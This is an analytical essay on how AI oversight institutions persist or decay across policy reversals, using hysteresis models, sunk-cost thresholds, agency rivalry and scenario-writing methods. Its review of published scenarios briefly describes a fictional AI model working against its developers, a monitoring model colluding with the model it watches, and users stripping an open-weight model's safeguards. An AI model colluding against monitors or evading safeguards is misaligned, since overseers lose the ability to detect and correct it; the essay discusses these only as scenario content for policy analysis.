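Put a government's stance on a scale of concern from 0 (no worry about AI's risks) to 1 (the most it could have), and call the number u. The simplest model makes the amount of oversight depend on u alone:

oversight = f(u)

If concern goes from 0.6 to 0.3 and back to 0.6, oversight ends at f(0.6), where it began. A more complicated f doesn't help, because the same input always gives the same output. The model therefore rules out both claims about reversals by assumption, since it allows no residues when concern is low and no losses when concern returns.

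Adding elections and chance changes less than one might expect. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, described an "Unstable Government Process" in which two parties prefer different institutions. In each period the ruling party gets its preferred institution, and so stays in power, with a probability of two-thirds. Otherwise the other party takes over. The chance that the party now in power will also be in power n periods later is

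1/2 + 1/2 × (1/3)^n

This is 67 percent after one period, 56 percent after two and 52 percent after three. If a period is a four-year term, who started hardly matters after 12 years.

Page explains this with the ergodic theorem. If a process has a limited number of possible states, its rules never change, and it can get from any state to any other, then its long-run pattern is the same wherever it began. A model with permanent memory must break at least one of these conditions, for example by having a state that nobody can leave. But policy makers rarely plan for the very long run, so a 20-year memory is long enough to matter to them.

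### Capacity that fades and recovers

Let K be the capacity of a testing unit, from 0 for none to 1 for the most it could achieve. K combines staff, skills, equipment and working relationships in one number, which is a large simplification. It moves towards a target at a speed proportional to the remaining distance:

dK/dt = (target − K) / τ

Here τ is the time constant, the time it takes to close about 63 percent of the distance. If the unit starts at K₀, its capacity after t years is

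K(t) = target + (K₀ − target) × e^(−t/τ)

Suppose capacity moves toward a target of 1 with a time constant of 4 years under a supportive government, and toward a target of 0.2 with a time constant of 1.5 years under neglect. Capacity falls faster than it grows because people can resign sooner than a government can replace them. It doesn't fall to zero because a neglected office still has its documents and a few staff.

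If a unit with a capacity of 0.6 is neglected for 1.5 years, roughly the time between the rescission of Biden's order and Trump's order of June 2026, its capacity falls to 0.2 + 0.4 × e^(−1), or about 0.35. When support returns, the unit takes 4 × ln(0.65/0.4) years, or about two years, to get back to 0.6.

This is lag, not hysteresis, because the final state is the same with or without the neglect. A similar unit with support throughout would have reached 0.73 by the swing back, so the neglected unit is then 0.38 behind. Under steady support the gap halves about every 2.8 years. After ten years it is 0.03, and both units are approaching 1.

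Lag can still lower average capacity. If supportive and neglectful governments alternate every four years, K settles into a cycle between about 0.24 and 0.72. Its average is 0.45, although the average of the two targets is 0.6, because the unit loses capacity faster than it builds it. The shortfall does not depend on where the unit began, since one full cycle removes about 97 percent of any initial difference between two units.

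In this model, the past affects the future only through the current value of K. If a unit is at 0.35, we can predict its future without knowing whether it fell from 0.6 or grew from 0.2. *Policy with stochastic hysteresis* (2021) makes the same distinction in climate economics, between models in which the whole path of emissions matters and models that need only a stock of past emissions, reduced each year by decay.

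Adding a threshold to the model turns this lag into hysteresis. Suppose that below a capacity of 0.3 a unit has too few experienced people to train recruits, so it sinks back to 0.2 even with ordinary support. Neglect takes the unit from 0.6 to 0.3 in about 2.1 years. If the government returns after 1.5 years, the unit recovers on its old budget, but after 2.5 years capacity has fallen to about 0.28 and that budget is no longer enough to rebuild it.

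*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a model with this structure. In the model, people's capacity to adapt when AI does more of their work has two stable levels, one high and one at zero. If heavy AI use lasts long enough to push the capacity below a critical level, returning AI use to its earlier level does not restore the capacity. The paper calls this "structural hysteresis, not merely slow adjustment". It proposes apprenticeships, protected practice and retraining to rebuild the capacity directly. For a testing unit, the equivalent would be a dedicated effort to bring back experienced staff, in addition to restoring its old funding.

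### Why governments keep institutions they would not create

Capacity changes gradually, but an office or a legal duty either exists or does not. Governments often keep an institution they would not set up today, partly because of the cost of starting and stopping one.

Suppose an institution costs c a year to run, and let u be the yearly value that the government puts on its work. Setting it up costs I once and closing it costs E once. The interest rate is r, which makes a steady yearly gain worth the gain divided by r. If the government expects its present concern to last, it compares the following:

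- It creates the institution if (u − c)/r is greater than I, which means u > c + rI.
- It closes the institution if (c − u)/r is greater than E, which means u < c − rE.

Between these two levels, the government neither creates the institution nor closes it. The two levels are r × (I + E) apart, so without one-off costs they would coincide and the model would have no memory. With a running cost of 0.3, one-off costs of 2 each and an interest rate of 5 percent, the government creates the institution when concern rises above 0.4 and closes it when concern falls below 0.2. When concern is 0.3, whether the institution exists depends on whether concern was last above 0.4 or below 0.2.

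Uncertainty makes the band much wider. The economist Avinash Dixit showed this for firms in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989). If a firm enters a market as soon as the price covers its costs, the price may fall the next month, after the firm has paid to enter. It does better to wait for a higher price. A firm that is losing money may stay in the market because, if it leaves and the price recovers, it must pay to enter again.

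A hypothetical firm has running costs of 1 a year, an entry cost of 4, no exit cost and an interest rate of 2.5 percent. If the price never changed, the firm would enter above 1.10 and leave below 1.00. If the price moves unpredictably by about 10 percent a year, Dixit's equations give thresholds of about 1.47 and 0.77. The gap between the thresholds is then seven times as wide, although the one-off costs are the same.

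*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* extends this kind of result to a wider range of assumptions about how the price moves. Larger one-off costs still tend to widen the band, but the effect of greater volatility depends on the kind of uncertainty. So we can't assume that frequent changes of government always make institutions harder to create and to close.

Dixit's argument fits governments imperfectly. A firm that considers leaving would itself have to pay to come back, but a president who dislikes an office has no reason to keep it open to spare a successor the cost of rebuilding it. Such a president would close it nearer to the simple threshold, c − rE, than to Dixit's lower one. Creating an office also takes time in Congress and fights with opponents, which budgets don't record.

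Two thresholds can also arise without one-off costs. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) models how the maximum penalty that the law can enforce for harm involving AI changes as such harm becomes harder to prove. In its baseline case, the maximum penalty collapses when an index of the difficulty of proof rises above 3.05, and recovers only when the index falls below 1.66. A reform that lowered the index to 2.5 would prevent the collapse if it came early enough, but would achieve little afterwards.

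### Several institutions at once

A government has many institutions, and their thresholds differ. The physicist Ferenc Preisach proposed a model for this kind of system in 1935, for magnets. It treats the whole as a collection of simple switches. Each one turns on when the input rises above its upper threshold and turns off when the input falls below its lower one. The output is a weighted sum:

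output = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is 1 if that switch is on and 0 if it is off, and each w is the switch's importance. Mayergoyz and Korman (2021) argue in *Economic Hysteresis and Its Mathematical Modeling* that the model suits economies even better than magnets, because firms actually make yes-or-no decisions, such as hiring and firing. Creating or abolishing an office is also a yes-or-no decision.

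The table follows six invented institutions while concern rises from 0 to 0.6, falls to 0.3 and returns to 0.6.

| Institution (illustrative) | Created above | Abolished below | At 0.3, rising | At 0.6 | At 0.3, after the fall | At 0.6 again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | 0.20 | 0.10 | Exists | Exists | Exists | Exists |
| Testing unit | 0.40 | 0.20 | – | Exists | Exists | Exists |
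| Technical guidance | 0.45 | 0.15 | – | Exists | Exists | Exists |
| Reporting duty | 0.50 | 0.40 | – | Exists | – | Exists |
| Programme on social harms | 0.55 | 0.35 | – | Exists | – | Exists |
| Licensing agency | 0.80 | 0.25 | – | – | – | – |
| **Number in existence** | | | **1** | **5** | **3** | **5** |

At a concern of 0.3, the government has one institution when concern is rising and three after it has fallen. The testing unit and the guidance are residues, because a government with that level of concern would not have created them. When concern returns to 0.6, the government has the same five institutions as at the first peak.

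The return is exact whatever thresholds we choose. Any institution that the government abolished during the fall existed when concern was at 0.6, so its upper threshold is below 0.6, and the government recreates it as concern rises back to 0.6. No extra institutions appear, because the government had already created every institution with an upper threshold below 0.6.

The same holds with a very large number of institutions. If they are spread evenly over all possible pairs of thresholds between 0 and 1, with the upper threshold above the lower, the share in existence when concern first rises to u is u². This gives 9 percent at 0.3 and 36 percent at 0.6. The fall back to 0.3 removes (0.6 − 0.3)², or 9 percent, and leaves 27 percent, three times the share that existed at 0.3 on the way up. The return to 0.6 restores the 9 percent that the fall removed.

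Physicists call this return-point memory. *Memory formation in matter* (2018) explains that returning the field applied to a magnet to an earlier turning point restores the magnet's earlier state, provided the field has stayed within the range set by its previous turning points. If concern then climbs to 0.7, the model retains no record of the dip. Mayergoyz and Korman call this the erasure property, because a larger swing erases the record of smaller ones within it.

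The Preisach model therefore supports the claim that a reversal does not restore the conditions before the policy, but not the claim that a swing back fails to restore the conditions before the reversal. The model also shows that institutions can stay missing after a swing back only because concern has not fully recovered. If concern recovers only to 0.52, the reporting duty returns but the programme on social harms does not. An observer who believed that concern had fully recovered would wrongly blame the reversal for the loss.

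In the model, only the turning points of concern matter, not how long it stays low, so a one-month dip has the same effect as a ten-year dip to the same level. This may be roughly right for a legal definition, which doesn't wear out, but it is wrong for a team of testers. A realistic model of AI oversight needs both switches for whether an office exists and a stock like K for how well it works. A testing unit could then survive a long reversal as a legal body but have hardly any capacity left.

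### When the return can fail

The exact return also depends on the thresholds staying the same, and a reversal may move them. For example, it could leave behind organised opponents who raise the level of concern needed to create the social harms programme from 0.55 to 0.65. A return to 0.6 would then restore only four of the five institutions.

A moving threshold prevents the return only if its shift depends on what happened in the past, as it does when opponents organise during one fight and remain organised for the next. Mayergoyz and Korman present a generalised model in which the thresholds instead shift with the current input, to represent an economy that keeps evolving. The erasure property still holds in that model.

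The return can also fail if institutions affect one another. *Profusion of Transition Pathways for Interacting Hysterons* (van Hecke, 2021) models switches that, when on, raise or lower each other's thresholds by fixed amounts. Three independent switches can produce only six patterns of transitions, all with return-point memory, but three interacting switches produced more than 15,000, most without it.

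Return-point memory can survive interaction between a system's parts. *Random-Field Ising Models of Hysteresis* reports it in models of magnets where a part that flips encourages its neighbours to flip the same way. Similarly, one government office can make the next easier to create, as when a testing unit makes it more useful to require reports. Return-point memory is more at risk when one office makes another harder to create. If an existing security agency raised the threshold for creating a civilian testing unit from 0.40 to 0.65, a concern of 0.6 would no longer be enough to create one.

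This result is about switches in physics, and no one has measured how much one AI office changes the case for another. But it does show that rivalry is what to model if the return is in doubt.

### When another agency takes the work

Suppose that the government wants testing again, and two agencies could do it. One is the civilian unit with capacity K, and the other is a rival with capacity R. In 2026 the National Security Agency was such a rival for tests of hacking ability. Let the civilian unit's chance of getting the work equal its share of the combined capacity:

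chance = K / (K + R)

If a rival's capacity is 0.5, a civilian unit whose capacity is still 0.6 has a chance of 0.6/1.1, or about 55 percent. After 1.5 years of neglect, the unit's capacity is 0.35 and its chance is about 41 percent. The government's concern is the same in both cases, so this part of the loss comes from the earlier neglect.

After this nearly even contest, the winner's capacity grows with practice at the supported rate, and the loser's fades at the neglected rate. If the civilian unit won, then after four years its capacity is 0.76 and the rival's is 0.22, so it would have a 77 percent chance of winning a new contest. If it lost, its capacity is 0.21 and the rival's is 0.82, so its chance would be 20 percent.

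Arthur's model of competing technologies behaves the same way. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), users arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose a natural preference is worth 3 points and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1. A user who prefers B will then choose A once A leads by more than 3 adopters.

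A's lead goes up or down by one at random with each new user until one technology leads by 4. Every later user then chooses that technology, and the market is locked in. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning, but if the first user prefers A, A's chance rises to 62.5 percent. Someone who knew all the preferences and all the benefits, but not the order in which users arrived, could predict that one technology would win but not which one.

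Arthur concludes that once a market has locked in, small subsidies to the excluded technology do not bring it back, while large ones can drive out the leader. When policy swings back, restoring the civilian unit's old budget would amount to a small subsidy if the rival had moved far ahead.

The lock-in depends on increasing returns. If each new adopter makes a technology less attractive, the market in Arthur's model keeps returning to an even split, and early events stop mattering. Testing could have increasing or diminishing returns. An agency that has tested ten AI models is better at testing the eleventh, but it may also be too busy to take it. Arthur notes that two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton. Similarly, a security agency could test for hacking while a civilian unit tests for other harms, without either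 excluding the other.

Pierson's (2000) *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* explains political path dependence by increasing returns, but Page argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Page finds that in many of the standard examples, path dependence comes from a constraint that makes one choice exclude another, such as a fixed budget. Two agencies that both improve with practice therefore shut each other out only if they compete for the same money, the same mandate or the same companies' time. If Congress funded both, the early lead of one would matter much less.

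Page also warns against seeing path dependence wherever a winner has grown stronger. Petrol cars benefited from increasing returns, but Page thinks they would have beaten electric ones in almost any rerun of history, because most Americans lived in the countryside and petrol was easier to carry there. The National Security Agency's lead in 2026 may be similar.

In the replacement model, the rival wins 59 percent of the time against the neglected civilian unit, but it would have won 45 percent of the time against a unit still at 0.6. If neglect never helps the civilian unit, it caused 14 of every 59 defeats, or a little under a quarter. An observer who sees the rival take over after a reversal would therefore usually be wrong to conclude that the reversal caused it.

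The lock-in is not complete either. In the long run the leader's capacity approaches 1 and the loser's approaches 0.2, so the loser has a 17 percent chance whenever the government reopens the question. With a contest every four years, the work would change hands after 24 years on average. If a losing agency's capacity could fall to zero instead of 0.2, its chance would already be down to about 3 percent after the first four years, and it might never win the work. Whether the arrangement is permanent depends on how much of a defeated office survives, so even a small remaining team is valuable.

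### Which numbers could anyone estimate?

| Parameter | Value used here | Evidence that could help | How good an estimate could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time constant under neglect | 1.5 years | Loss of skill in factories; records of neglected offices | Rough |
| Time constant under support | 4 years | Hiring and output of offices that governments rebuilt | Rough |
| Capacity that survives neglect | 0.2 | Staff and work of offices that lost their funds | Rough |
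| Thresholds for creation and abolition | 0.10 to 0.80 | Dates on which governments created and closed institutions | Upper or lower limits only |
| Rival's capacity | 0.5 | Budgets and staff numbers, often classified | Poor |
| Rule for choosing an agency | K / (K + R) | Past contests between agencies | Very poor |

Researchers can estimate a Preisach model well when they have many decisions to observe. *Worker Utility as Hysteresis* (2026) uses the outcomes of actual transactions to derive the thresholds at which gig workers accept jobs. Engineers who study magnets have an even better method, because they can raise and lower the field as they like and record the response. Mayergoyz and Korman point out that nobody can do this to an economy, so the model's weights have to come from data on individual firms.

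AI governance has only a handful of institutions and one large swing in concern, and each event shows only whether concern was above or below a threshold. The survival of the American testing unit in 2025 shows that concern did not fall below the unit's lower threshold, but not how close it came. Concern also needs to be measured separately, for example through votes or budget requests, because inferring it from the institutions that exist and then using it to explain why they exist would be circular.

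Time constants are easier, although the available figures come from other fields. With the 1.5 years used here, the unit loses about half of its capacity above the floor in a year, which is close to Thompson's range for wartime shipyards. At Argote's much faster rate, 1.5 years of neglect would reduce the unit's capacity from 0.6 to 0.20, recovery would take 2.8 years, and the unit's chance against the rival would be 29 percent. At Benkard's rate for Lockheed, capacity would fall to 0.39, recovery would take 1.7 years, and the chance would be 44 percent.

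The result also depends on the rule for choosing an agency. To represent officials who pick the stronger candidate more reliably, we could square both capacities before comparing them. The civilian unit's chance then falls from 59 to 33 percent, a drop of 26 points instead of 14 under the original rule. Combining the squared rule with Argote's rate lowers the chance to 14 percent. Changing only two of the assumptions could therefore move the earlier 41 percent to anywhere from 14 to 44 percent.

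A model's headline result can easily understate such uncertainty. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models how institutions lose the capacity to challenge decisions made by advanced AI. A chart gives the time until the loss becomes irreversible as 18 years, plus or minus 3. But when Sahoo varies the two decay rates within plausible limits, the estimate ranges from 8 to 50 years.

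The rates are borrowed too, from studies of outsourcing, privatisation and individual memory. For skills that nobody uses, Sahoo cites losses of 5 to 20 percent a month but arrives at a yearly rate of 8 to 12 percent. Even 5 percent a month compounds to a loss of 46 percent over a year, well above that yearly rate.

Sahoo reports that every scenario reaches the point of no return and treats this as a sign that the result is robust. However, the model's main equation only multiplies capacity by a number no greater than one and has no term for training or hiring, so capacity can never rise. Varying the rates changes how soon the decline becomes irreversible, but it can't test whether the decline must happen, because the equation assumes it.

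The replacement model has a similar weakness. Its formula makes the civilian unit's chances fall whenever K does, so the model cannot be evidence that neglect hurts those chances. It can show how large the effect would be under stated assumptions, and which assumption matters most.

Some conclusions don't require estimates. If capacity always recovers under support, it ends at the same level for any positive time constants, so slow hiring alone can't establish hysteresis. If institutions are independent and their thresholds are fixed, a full swing back returns them exactly to their earlier state, whatever the thresholds are. Anyone who claims that a full swing back failed must therefore identify a threshold that moved or a rival that interfered. But whether the civilian unit's chance is above or below one-half depends on numbers that nobody has measured, and a range stated with its assumptions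 would reflect that uncertainty better than any single percentage.

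## How can a written scenario carry residues from one period to the next?

A written scenario can carry residues from one period to the next if the writer lists what the old policy left behind at every change of stance and starts the next period from that list. Without the list, the writer can easily say that a government "restores oversight" in 2033 and forget that the people who did that work left in 2029.

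### The record of residues

The list, or record, has seven entries. The right-hand column fills them in for American AI oversight at the end of 2026.

| What the author writes down | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Abolished | The federal duty to report large training runs |
| Converted | AISI, now a national security tester and industry's contact point |
| Moved | The lead on tests of hacking ability, now with the NSA |
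| Left alone | The TRAINS task force and most of NIST's risk framework |
| Who holds the expertise | Probably a few dozen testers at the unit, plus the NSA, UK AISI and the developers |
| Which laws remain | The Defense Production Act and several state laws, but no statute for the unit |
| What nobody can undo | Open-weight releases, and the loss of any training records that companies did not keep |

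The author should fill in the record before deciding what happens next, to avoid keeping whichever office the plot needs. Every change after that needs a cause. If the record for 2030 shows ten testers and the story has sixty in 2032, the author has to explain who hired the other fifty, who paid them, and where they learned the job.

For each law, the record should also show who can change it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI rules that inform people or let them challenge decisions, argues that the form of an instrument determines how long a protection lasts, with statutes outlasting directives. This is a good first guess, but the paper's own examples include exceptions on both sides. An executive measure persisted across administrations, while European legislators enacted duties for high-risk AI systems and then deferred them to December 2027. The record should therefore also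 include the date each law takes effect.

A hostile successor can exploit some residues. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) deals with governments that use AI in their own administration. Officials set up records and stable review criteria to keep these systems accountable, but the paper warns that a later government can learn from these how to get contested actions through review. A scenario author should therefore ask what a hostile successor could do with each surviving institution, such as a testing unit that holds frontier models without their safeguards.

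### Sixteen histories or a few stocks

Suppose a government can either support or oppose oversight in each period. If only its present stance matters, the author needs two descriptions per period, however long the scenario runs. But if the full history matters, the number of histories doubles with each period, reaching four after two periods, sixteen after four, and more than a thousand after ten. Few people would write or read even sixteen versions of the same decade.

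Even without histories, there can be too many possible scenarios to write up. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, is an example. Its first edition combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties about AI, which gave 32 combinations. The office removed the implausible or incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. All 32 combinations describe a single year, 2030. If any of the 32 could follow each of them a few years later, there would be 1,024 sequences.

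Tracking stocks avoids most of this work, because different histories often leave the same stocks behind. Suppose that just two things matter. One is staffing, which depends on the last two periods. The other is a law, which Congress passes in the first supportive period and nobody repeals. Histories that end with the same two periods then have the same staffing, and every history with a supportive period in it has the law. The sixteen histories leave only five different situations:

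- support in both of the last two periods, with the law
- support in the last period only, with the law
- support in the second-to-last period only, with the law
- no support in either, with the law from an earlier period
- no support at any time, and no law

The scenario writer writes a rule for how each stock changes under each stance, instead of writing out every history. Four stocks and two stances need eight rules. After ten periods, there are still five things to track, the four stocks and the current stance.

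The choice of stocks to keep depends on the event the scenario is about. For a scenario about a dangerous model that is ready for release, a stock matters if it changes what the government can do about that model. The stock should also take longer than one period to rebuild, since the present stance already accounts for anything that rebuilds faster. Budget and staff usually move together, so one of them is enough. It helps if outsiders can observe the stock, because they can then check the scenario against events.

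Four stocks meet these criteria reasonably well for AI testing: experienced testers, legal authority, the government's knowledge of what developers have trained, and the most capable model with openly available weights. Organised opposition is a possible fifth, which matters a lot in a scenario about elections or new laws but much less in one about the month before a release. Adding a stock with only two levels can double the number of situations, so three or four stocks is a sensible limit.

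### What persists in published scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, contains a policy change and its reversal only four months apart. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose newest model seems to be working against its developers. In October 2027, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using the model. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to continue and one in which it votes 6–4 to slow down.

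In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts the model down and builds one whose reasoning people can read. In February 2028 the president goes back to racing China under the slogan "We win, they lose". Much of the slowdown survives this turn. The committee keeps its powers, and OpenBrain keeps the computing power that the government made its American rivals sell to it. A rule from November 2027 lets committee members see the logs of one another's conversations with the models, which affects the presidential election because no member can get campaign advice in secret. The readable reasoning is less durable. The third model in the new series "wasn't exactly transparent", yet researchers let it design its successor.

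In the race ending, oversight survives only in form. OpenBrain still uses three older models to monitor the newest one, but two are obsolete and the third is colluding with the newest. A record of which oversight bodies exist would not show this, which is a reason for an author to record their capacity separately.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the story one period at a time, repeatedly asking "what would happen next". That probably explains why so much carries over, even though they kept no formal record.

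*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios with two endings each. In the ending called "Decentralised Mayhem", governments decline to restrict open-weight models in 2027. A research collective breaks the safeguards on one such model, uncensored versions spread online, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. In 2028 the United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of large models, but "rollback is impossible" for those already online.

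"Silicon Blackmail" has a less obvious residue, governments' growing dependence on three companies. The companies become so important to the economy that when the EU tries to tighten its data rules, they threaten to withdraw and the EU gives in. American states then face the same threat over audits of AI used in hiring and lending. Because the governments keep all their formal powers, a record that listed only laws would show no change.

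"Unstable Pause" is the ending closest to a real policy reversal. In 2029 the United States and China agree to keep more capable models off the market. Two years later a new American president lets one company run AI research agents for a year, but only on isolated government computers that continuously send data to CAISI. This partial reversal keeps part of the oversight. The pause also leaves a harmful residue. Because companies cannot release their best models, outside safety researchers have only older ones to study, and research on controlling AI falls behind.

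The Government Office for Science's five scenarios contain no reversal of British policy because the office left out any action by the UK government, so that officials could test their own policies against each future. The office notes that the real future could move from one scenario into another, but it doesn't say what would carry over. If the world moved from "Open Frontier", where open models nearly match closed ones, to "Augmented Growth", where allied countries share safety standards, the open models would still be in circulation. An official who read only the second scenario would not expect them.

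*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's sequel to its *AI 2027*, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the central proposal as a "verified slowdown" agreed between the major powers.

The plan's supporters consider reversal mainly as a danger of stricter plans. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that they expect a complete and permanent pause to collapse within years or decades, after which the race would resume, perhaps in worse conditions. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes a similar argument against the plan itself, saying that it does not establish why either country would keep to the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change. Although a record of residues can't resolve this objection, it would require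 the planners to specify what would remain if one country left the deal in 2034, such as a list of the other country's data centres, monitoring equipment inside them, and inspectors who know how they work.

### What climate scientists do about overshoot

Climate scientists have a more developed version of this problem. In an overshoot, global warming exceeds a limit such as 1.5 degrees for a time and then falls back to it. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024) showed that the world after an overshoot differs from a world that never overshot. It used two detailed models of the Earth to compare futures in which the temperature overshoots and returns with futures in which it levels off. Regional climates differed on a scale of centuries, especially in the far north, where the slow response of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation has its most visible effects.

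They also doubted that the return would happen on schedule. They ran a simpler model 2,237 times with the same emissions but different assumptions about how strongly the climate responds. In some runs warming peaked below 1.5 degrees, and in others it passed that level and kept rising. In the middle half of the runs, getting back to 1.5 degrees by 2100 required removing between zero and 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. Methods other than planting forests now remove about 2 million tonnes a year. A government that weakens AI oversight on the assumption that a successor can restore it likewise relies on a capacity that may not exist.

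A later study, *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, published in October 2026, followed the Atlantic circulation and Greenland's ice sheet through the same simulated warming and cooling. The circulation weakened and then recovered, which is lag rather than hysteresis. The ice sheet did show hysteresis, because it kept shrinking as temperatures fell, though more slowly. By the time temperatures were back at their pre-industrial level, the melting had committed the world to between 0.2 and 5 metres of sea-level rise, depending on how warm it had become.

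The effects of a temperature overshoot depend on how long it lasts as well as how high it peaks. *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* cites an estimate that each decade above 1.5 degrees adds about 4 centimetres to sea level in 2300. *Irreversible glacier change and trough water for centuries after overshooting 1.5 °C* describes similarly lasting effects on mountain glaciers. Cooling can't bring back extinct species, and *Risks to biodiversity from temperature overshoot pathways* projects that damage to biodiversity will depend on how fast, how long and how far the world warms. A record for AI policy should likewise include how long a hostile period lasted, because four years of neglect do more harm to a team of testers than four months, even if the stance is the same.

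Schleussner and his colleagues propose classifying futures by how warming peaks and declines, so that two futures with the same final temperature can fall into different categories. AI scenario writers could copy both this classification and the comparison with a future that reaches the same end by another route. Their results will be much rougher, because they have to estimate how fast testers leave, whereas climate scientists can calculate ice loss from physics.

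### Two paths to the same stance in 2034

The following example starts from the American record of December 2026, when the unit had about 40 testers and no statute. Its numbers are illustrative. The example has two paths, and in both the government supports oversight for three of the seven years from 2027 to 2033 and opposes it for the other four. Two supportive years add 30 experienced testers, and two hostile years halve the number of testers. Developers release the weights of a frontier model only when the government is hostile.

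| | Early Law | Late Start |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | Supportive. Congress gives the unit a statute with power to demand test results and delay a release by 60 days. Testers rise to 70. | Hostile. The unit gets no law and little money. Testers fall to 20. |
| 2029–30 | Hostile. A new president can't repeal the law but tells the unit not to use it. Testers fall to 35. | Hostile. A developer releases a frontier model's weights in 2030. Testers fall to 10. |
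| 2031–32 | Hostile. A developer releases a frontier model's weights in 2032. Testers fall to 18. | Supportive after an accident. The president acts by executive order, since Congress is divided. Testers rise to 40. |
| 2033 | Supportive. A new president starts using the law again. Testers rise to 33. | Supportive. A new president keeps the policy. Testers rise to 55. |

In January 2034 the two governments want oversight equally and spend the same amount on it. A developer announces that it will release a new model in 30 days. Its own tests suggest that the model could help people with little training make a biological weapon. A proper government test takes 1,100 person-days of work by experienced testers.

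The 55 testers in Late Start finish in 20 working days, just before the release. They have also tested the company's last few models, so they know where to look. In Early Law, 33 testers need 33 working days, and the last company model the unit examined closely dates from 2028. But the law lets the unit delay the release, so it also finishes in time.

Suppose the tests confirm the danger. If the developer cooperates, Late Start handles the model better because its testers work faster and know more. If the developer refuses, Late Start's government has no law to compel it. Officials can plead, or improvise as they did with export controls in June 2026. Early Law's government can hold the model back for the rest of the 60 days while the company adds safeguards or the president asks a court or Congress for more time.

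The open models are a disadvantage for Early Law. On that path, a model from 2032 is in circulation with its safeguards removed by users. If it already gives much of the same help as the new model, delaying the new one protects the public less. In Late Start, the newest such model is from 2030 and can do less. Both paths had four hostile years, but Early Law had them later, when a released model was more dangerous. A scenario that tracked only the government's stance would describe January 2034 identically for both paths.

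*Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) proposes a similar experiment for university rules. It fixes who acts, what they do, who oversees them and several other details, and then gives the AI more independence in three steps until the rules fail. The same can be done here by making the models harder to test. Late Start's testers have 30 days before the release, or about 21 working days, and can complete about 1,150 days of work. Early Law's testers have 90 days, or about 64 working days, and can complete about 2,100. If models become much harder to test, Early Law's legal power to wait is worth more than Late Start's extra staff.

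An expiry clause could overturn this. If the law in Early Law had the five-year limit in H.R. 9363, the House bill on the testing unit, it would lapse in 2032 under a hostile president, and by 2034 that path would have fewer testers and no law.

### Five questions to check the record

An author can compare the record with events by asking questions with a date and a clear test. The first question matters most for telling the two paths apart. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June 2026 that the draft Great American AI Act would formally authorise the testing unit with $100 million a year, ten times its present budget.

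| Question | Resolves "yes" if | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Will the US testing unit have a statute by 3 January 2029? | An enacted federal law establishes or authorises the NIST unit or its direct successor, under any name. Funding alone does not count. | Legal authority |
| Will the unit be recruiting on 1 December 2027? | Its careers page lists at least three teams as hiring. If the page is gone, the federal jobs site must list at least three technical vacancies at the unit. | Testers |
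| Will the unit publish results for an American frontier model in 2027? | A US government website carries a report, dated 2027, with at least one numerical result for a named model from an American developer. | Public knowledge |
| If a president revokes Executive Order 14409 by the end of 2030, will the unit's agreements survive? | One year later, public statements by the unit or the companies confirm agreements in force with at least three of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Without a revocation, the question is void. | Persistence after a reversal |
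| Will a developer openly release a model that it rates as dangerous by the end of 2028? | Anyone can download the weights, and the developer's own published assessment puts the model at a level that requires extra safeguards against biological misuse. | What nobody can undo |

The question about agreements is the most direct test of hysteresis, but it may never resolve. The recruitment question is easy to check, but its answer is weak evidence about skill. The last question depends on honest ratings, and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to rate it as safe.

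### Is a detailed scenario less believable?

Every entry in a record makes the whole story less probable. If a path contains eight independent events and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all eight happen is about 17 percent. Yet readers tend to find a more detailed story more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher estimates, although the longer story can't be more likely than the shorter one. A careful record may therefore make readers more confident in a scenario even though the added detail makes it less likely.

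This is a sound objection to treating any single path as a forecast. Probabilities make more sense for broad classes of futures. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the planners behind *AI 2040* give a 5 to 20 percent chance to their plan "or something like it", which is a much broader class of futures than their exact story.

The comparison between Early Law and Late Start depends on fewer details than a forecast would. It claims only that two governments with the same stance can deal differently with the same model if their records differ. Details that the paths share, such as the date of the announcement, don't affect that claim. The details that differ must be plausible, and the main one is that a hostile president can reduce a staff more easily than repeal a law, as happened with the pandemic office that Congress created in 2022.

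A vague scenario also rests on assumptions, but they are unstated. "Oversight returns in 2033" assumes that there are testers to hire, that a law or the companies' goodwill gives them access, and that no other agency has taken over the work. The chance that all three hold may be lower than the chance of the gloomier scenario that a record would produce.

Detail can also expose a weak policy. In an interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo recommended what he calls scenario scrutiny, in which people who propose a policy should be able to describe a concrete future where it helps. Strict liability for AI companies, for example, sounds useful in general, but the threat of a lawsuit over some later harm may not change the immediate decisions of a company that suspects its best model is unsafe, uses it only internally, and has a rival two months behind.

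A vivid story can still mislead its readers. An author can reduce the risk by leaving out details that don't change any entry in the record, and by assigning probabilities to questions that events will settle rather than to the story.
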